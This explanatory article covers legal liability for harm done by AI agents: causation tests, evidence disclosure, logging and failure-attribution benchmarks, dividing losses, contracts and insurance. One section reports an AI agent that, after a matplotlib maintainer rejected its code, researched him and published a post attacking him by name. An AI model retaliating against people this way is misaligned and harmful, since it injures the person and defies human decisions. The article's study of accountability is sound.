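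The effect of a claimant's own fault on compensation varies between legal systems. California reduces damages in proportion to that fault, many other states refuse any compensation once the claimant's share reaches about half, and a few refuse it if she was even slightly to blame. The EU's new product liability rules let courts reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's fault contributed to the damage. In England, damages generally aren't reduced if the vendor broke a contractual promise that didn't depend on taking care, so the designer may do better to sue for breach of contract, if its terms let her.

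Her carelessness doesn't reduce anyone else's claim. If the agent also destroyed the computer of a neighbour who did nothing wrong, he shouldn't lose 40% of his compensation because she had changed a setting.

The 2018 act on automated vehicles goes further. Under it, the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of a car if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate. A similar rule for agents would deny compensation to someone who lost her savings after ignoring a clear warning and giving an experimental agent full access to her bank account, if nobody else was at fault. The rule would be much harsher if applied to someone who had merely kept the vendor's default settings.

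## What happens when several parties contributed to the harm?

A neighbour who loses his computer to someone else's agent may have claims against both the vendor and the careless user. To win either claim, he has to prove that the defendant's fault caused the loss. That can be hard because, as Enyo Law points out, no company in an AI supply chain can see all of it. If several parties are liable, a court may also have to decide how much each one pays, and who bears the unpaid share if one of them has no money.

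### Faults that combine

Courts normally apply the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault. In the earlier example, a letting company's agent turned off the heating in an empty flat, and the company had set no minimum temperature. If a minimum would have saved the pipes, the company's carelessness caused the flood in the flat below. According to Burges Salmon, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no particular difficulty in applying this test to AI in general.

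The but-for test fails when several faults combine. Suppose the pipes freeze after ten hours without heating. The model's developer, the vendor and the letting company each make a careless error, and each error adds six hours without heating. If any one of them had not made its error, the other two errors would still have kept the heating off for twelve hours and the pipes would have frozen, so no single error counts as a cause under the test.

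| Who was careless | Hours without heating | Do the pipes burst? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18 | Yes |
| Any two | 12 | Yes |
| Only one | 6 | No |

Each company can truthfully say that the pipes would have burst even without its error. On a strict "but for" test, the neighbour would lose his claims against all three, although his flat would have stayed dry if they had all taken care.

If several parties' carelessness contributed to one harm, and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, a claimant in English law may only have to show that the defendant's carelessness materially contributed. English courts already use this "material contribution" rule in some industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" not to use it for AI.

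According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the rule applies only when there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have happened without their combined actions. If a power cut would have frozen the pipes that night anyway, none of the three companies would be liable. Many American courts deal with combined faults by asking whether each fault was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

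### What the agent would have done otherwise

Even with only one fault, it may be unclear what the agent would have done without it, because an agent can act differently in the same situation. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the taskforce expects experts to help by running experiments, such as rerunning prompts under different conditions.

If an agent deletes a family's photos after its vendor left a warning about backups out of its instructions, an expert can estimate the chance that the omission caused the loss by running the task with and without the warning. If the agent deletes the photos in 30 of 1,000 runs without the warning and 10 of 1,000 runs with it, about 10 of the 30 deletions would have happened anyway, so the chance that the missing warning caused this one is 20 in 30, or 67%. A civil claimant needs more than 50%, so the family would probably win on this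 point. With 18 deletions without the warning and 10 with it, the chance would be 8 in 18, or 44%, and they would probably lose.

English judges have been cautious about statistical arguments of this kind. The expert would also need to test the version of the model that deleted the photos, and to run it enough times to rule out chance.

The family might then turn to *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and no one could establish scientifically which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make an employer liable. The taskforce thinks the opacity of AI might lead a court to take a similar approach. In the second experiment the missing warning raised the risk by 80%, which looks material. But courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, and a judge may be reluctant to call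 proof impossible when an experiment has produced an answer, even if that answer doesn't help the claimant.

A developer might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm. California's AB 316 rules out that kind of defence. Mandagere reports that in England the taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose acts usually don't break the chain even when deliberate.

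### When the defendant has the evidence

A claimant can't run experiments if the vendor kept no record of what the agent saw. English courts can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's own breach of duty made the case hard to prove. They did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer had failed to measure the noise its staff worked in. The taskforce suggests treating a developer the same way if it should have recorded certain inputs and didn't.

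Courts can also infer carelessness from the event itself, as in Anat Lior's example of a driverless car that runs a red light. But when several companies are involved, a court may be able to infer that someone was careless without being able to tell who. Lior told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

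*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a medical case, offers a way to deal with uncertainty about who caused the harm. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. California's highest court allowed an inference of negligence against everyone who had been in charge of him, which left each of them to explain what had happened. The companies behind an agent are in a similar position, since they have the records and the victim doesn't. But later courts have mostly limited the decision to medical cases.

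The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability has more detailed rules. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and consider trade secrets. It can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a million lines of raw logs might not be enough. The court then makes certain presumptions, which the defendant may try to rebut.

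| What the claimant can establish | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
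| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

These rules could help the neighbour. An agent that turns off the heating in January without being told to has obviously malfunctioned, and burst pipes are a typical result. He could therefore have a strong claim against the vendor without finding out which instruction the model misread.

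### Records that lead back to a person

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Investigators would need to know when each work was copied, which ScraperBot and model version copied it, what that agent had read, and what command it gave. They would also need to know which agent launched the ScraperBot, with what instructions and permissions, and whose request started the task. If the log began with the ScraperBot, they could trace the copying only to software, which nobody can sue.

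*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, sets out the main tools for tracing who contributed to a harm. Agent identifiers tell a website or another agent that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly who is behind it. Real-time monitoring can catch a problem as it happens, and activity logs let people reconstruct it later. The paper also warns that these tools can reduce privacy, since a full record of what someone's agent does is a detailed record of that person's life.

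Logging within one company is fairly well developed. Commercial tools such as LangSmith and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability organise a run by its components, actions and dependencies (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*). For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded every exchange between agents and their models without changing the agents' code. A business that deploys agents would therefore struggle to argue that keeping logs was impractical.

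Identifiers that work between companies are less common. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has put a cryptographic signature on its web requests since 2025, so a website can check that they come from OpenAI. The signature doesn't name the user, and a victim would probably need a court order to get the name. Perplexity declined to identify its shopping agent to Amazon. Someone who runs open-source agent software on their own computer can leave the identifier out.

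### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh ran into this problem in February 2026 as a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used free software library for drawing charts. He rejected a code change from an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun because the project was keeping that task for human newcomers. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that attacked him by name, accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own status.

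Shambaugh could see the agent's account but not who ran it. The agent appeared to run on OpenClaw, the open-source software used in the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, so there was no central operator who could identify its owner or switch it off. The platform that hosted the account or the company that supplied the model may have had useful records, but neither had any obvious duty to give them to him.

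The agent posted an apology. Later, someone anonymously claimed to be its operator and described the project as an experiment in contributing to scientific software. This person denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They also shared the agent's personality instructions, which told it to have strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh learned more about how the attack might have happened, but he still had no named person to sue.

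Under English law, a defamation claim would depend on whether the operator was a publisher of the post. Mishcon de Reya explains that the taskforce would ask whether the operator "participated in, or authorised" publication, and that someone who reviews the text beforehand is more likely to count as a publisher. An operator who never reads the agent's posts therefore seems safer than one who checks them, which gives operators a reason not to check. A court could reduce this problem by treating the decision to give an agent a blog and let it post freely as authorisation.

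### Finding the step that went wrong

Besides identifying the operator, someone has to find the decisive step in a log that may contain hundreds of steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents, labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. Logs from the automatically generated systems average about nine steps, according to one later description, and those from hand-crafted systems average about 29.

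| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best scores, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, short logs, August 2026 | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, long logs, August 2026 | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Bakish and colleagues improved the results by having one agent map which steps in the log reused earlier work and another trace the error backwards through that map. On the short logs, their system came within three steps of the correct step 84% of the time. This is a lenient test, because a window of three steps either way can cover most of a nine-step log.

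Newer models may do better on long logs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report that Claude Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39% of them. Their percentages imply that they tested only 28 long logs, so 39% is 11 correct answers and isn't a fair comparison with the table. They also found that small models' internal activity often contains information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. On the short logs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step at most 14% of the time, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity found it 48% of the time.

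Investigators can trace a failure much more accurately when they can see more of the record. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with full records, including the instructions and messages each agent received. With these records, their main method found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it saw little beyond the agents' outputs. The figure rose to 33% when the method could also rerun the system. They also estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably explained from outputs alone. A victim who obtains only an agent's messages and actions may therefore lack the most important evidence.

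These scores also depend on a judgment about who was responsible. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the fact-checking agent. A court could reasonably blame the people behind both agents. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to assigning one decisive error to each failure and proposes a benchmark that accepts several explanations.

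*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a larger successor that uses something close to the "but for" test. Its makers took runs that had succeeded, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. This gives good evidence of what caused each failure. But every run has a single decisive error by design, so the benchmark can't show how well a method handles three errors like those that burst the pipes.

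A method that always identified the agent at fault would still identify only a piece of software. If the log shows that a planning agent gave a bad order, the cause might be how the developer trained it, the instructions the vendor wrote or the permissions the deployer granted.

### From the agent's design to human fault

Mukherjee and Chang propose an approach they call "operational agency", in which a court would examine three features of an AI agent as evidence about the people who made and used it. They don't want the law to treat the agent itself as a person.

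| Feature of the agent | Where a court would look | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The scoring rule used in training, and the examples used to adjust the model | What the people behind it intended |
| Predictions | Risk scores and warnings in the logs, and what the training data contained | What they should have foreseen |
| Safeguards | Design choices that reduce risk | Whether they took reasonable care |

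Rewarding a model for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of the developer's intent. A goal such as maximising engagement regardless of the consequences might only suggest recklessness or negligence. Mukherjee and Chang would then map the connections between people, companies and agents in a graph, and use it to divide the fault among them.

The method is most convincing for goals and safeguards, because people choose these and usually leave a record. If the matplotlib agent's personality file is genuine, it is useful evidence against the operator, who let the agent publish without review and told it not to back down. An agent's explanation of why it attacked someone would be much less reliable.

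Mukherjee and Chang go too far in suggesting that a developer can't claim ignorance of a risk that its training data reflected. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, so nearly every known danger would count as foreseeable, and the test would no longer separate careful developers from careless ones. Mukherjee and Chang accept that courts would have to work out the limits. A warning in the agent's own log is better evidence of foreseeability, especially if the agent flagged the same danger repeatedly and nobody had built in a way to stop it. Companies might respond by not recording such warnings, unless courts treat missing records as they did in *Keefe*.

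A graph can show that both the vendor's instructions and the deployer's permissions influenced a harmful action, but someone still has to judge how much each mattered.

### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose an agent causes a loss of $10 million, and a court finds the developer 30% responsible, the vendor 20% and the deployer 50%. The deployer is bankrupt and has no insurance. How much the victim receives depends on the rule for dividing liability.

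Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, which then has to recover what it can from the others. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for other losses, such as pain and distress. The last row of the table assumes $6 million of economic losses and $4 million of other losses.

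| Rule | Developer pays | Vendor pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Several only | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| California's mixture | $4.8 million | $3.2 million | $8 million |

In the first and last rows, the two solvent companies split the deployer's unpaid part in proportion to their own shares. They don't have to pay the victim in that proportion, because under joint and several liability the victim could collect all $10 million from the vendor, which would then have to seek $6 million from the developer. Other American states combine the rules differently. In Texas, a defendant is generally jointly liable only if it is more than half responsible, so this victim would receive $5 million.

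Joint and several liability is defensible here because someone has to bear the missing $5 million, and the vendor, unlike the victim, was at fault. The vendor also chose to do business with the deployer and could have asked for proof of insurance. The result still looks harsh, since the vendor was 20% responsible and ends up paying at least 40%, and vendors may refuse to sell to small businesses that might not be able to pay their share. Under several liability, a group of companies could put most of the risky decisions in a subsidiary with hardly any money, much as the taxi owner in *Walkovszky* kept his cabs in ten small companies, and victims could then be unable to collect the subsidiary's share.

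English law generally holds wrongdoers jointly and severally liable when they cause the same damage. A party that has paid can claim a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. As Mills & Reeve explain, the hospital trust with the faulty diagnostic tool could use this act to claim against the tool's developer.

The European Union's directive also makes companies jointly and severally liable, and they can't reduce what they owe by showing that a third party contributed to the harm. An ordinary deployer counts as a third party because it isn't liable under the directive. If the directive covered the $10 million in damage, and the product and the model inside it were both defective, the vendor and developer would owe the full amount between them even though the bankrupt deployer was half to blame.

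### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Florida mostly uses several liability, and a fatal crash in Key Largo shows the effect. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering but needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

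In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Exlitem's *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash* reports total damages of $329 million, of which $200 million were punitive. Tesla owed 33% of the remaining $129 million or so in compensation, which came to $42.6 million, plus all the punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee's share of the compensation was about $86 million, but he had already settled, so the victims could recover only what he had agreed to pay toward it.

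Much of the dispute was about a "collision snapshot", a log of what the car's cameras had detected. The car sent it to Tesla moments after the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the victims' lawyers for years that it didn't have the data. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how the lawyers hired a hacker, who found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the car's computer. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay the cost of retrieving it.

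The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the victims' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him. Both sides accepted the data but disagreed about who should have acted on it. Lawyers will probably disagree about the same thing when the evidence is an AI agent's log.

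In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) supports Tesla and lists the three features that the victims said the car should have had:

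- limits on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It also objects that the punitive damages are nearly five times the compensation Tesla owes. They are only about one and a half times the victims' full $129 million in compensation, so the court's choice of comparison could matter a great deal.

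Electrek reports that the Florida attorney general's office has made arguments to the appeals court that overlap with a state bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026, and the appeal was still pending in August.

The missing features all have rough equivalents for agents. A vendor can limit which systems an agent may enter, check whether the person approving its actions is reading them, and make it stop before it does something irreversible. The jury also accepted that a manufacturer can be liable even when the user was obviously careless. But Tesla told drivers to watch the road at all times, whereas companies sell agents partly on the promise that nobody has to watch them. A user who relies on that promise should often bear a smaller share than McGee did. The case is a poor guide to purely financial losses, which American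 product liability law usually doesn't cover.

### Contracts that shift the loss

Burges Salmon says the taskforce expects that the companies behind an agent will generally divide liability among themselves mainly by contract. In these contracts, a cap limits how much one company can recover from another, often to the fees paid over the previous year. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, such as when a vendor agrees to pay if someone sues its customer.

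A contractual cap on liability can change how the $10 million loss is divided. Suppose this time that the deployer is solvent and pays the victim in full. It could normally recover $3 million from the developer and $2 million from the vendor, and would bear the other $5 million itself. If its contract caps the vendor's liability at $200,000, the vendor bears only 2% of the loss even though the court considers it 20% responsible. The deployer then recovers $3.2 million in total and bears $6.8 million.

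The victim never signed the contract between the vendor and the deployer, so its liability cap doesn't limit the victim's claim against the vendor. An indemnity from the deployer doesn't limit that claim either, and it protects the vendor only if the deployer can pay. If the deployer had promised to cover all the vendor's losses and then gone bankrupt, the vendor would still have to pay the victim under joint and several liability, and would probably recover little or nothing from the deployer.

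Small businesses have little power to negotiate these terms. Large developers commonly promise to protect business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but those promises don't help a customer whose agent has deleted someone's files. Under English law, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms have to be reasonable.

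The directive gives small software companies extra protection. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree not to recover any compensation from that company if the software is defective. The victim can still claim against either company. This lets a start-up sell a component to a large vendor without risking bankruptcy over a single claim, if the vendor is willing to bear the loss.

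### What insurers exclude and offer

Insurance could pay what the bankrupt deployer can't. In England, the victim of an insolvent company can usually claim directly from its liability insurer. But the policy has to cover the harm, and many older policies don't mention AI, so insurers may dispute whether they cover it.

Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. An agent built on a language model would probably fall within them, because it generates text and code. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It would apply to claims arising from almost any use of AI, so a company could lose cover because an employee had used an AI tool for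 part of the work.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tests agents against its own safety standard and links insurance to the result. That link gives vendors a reason to fix problems before anyone gets hurt, provided the tests resemble the agent's actual work.

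A deployer should check what its insurance policy excludes and the most it will pay. If the bankrupt deployer had had $1 million of insurance, a victim in a state with several liability would have received $6 million of the $10 million.
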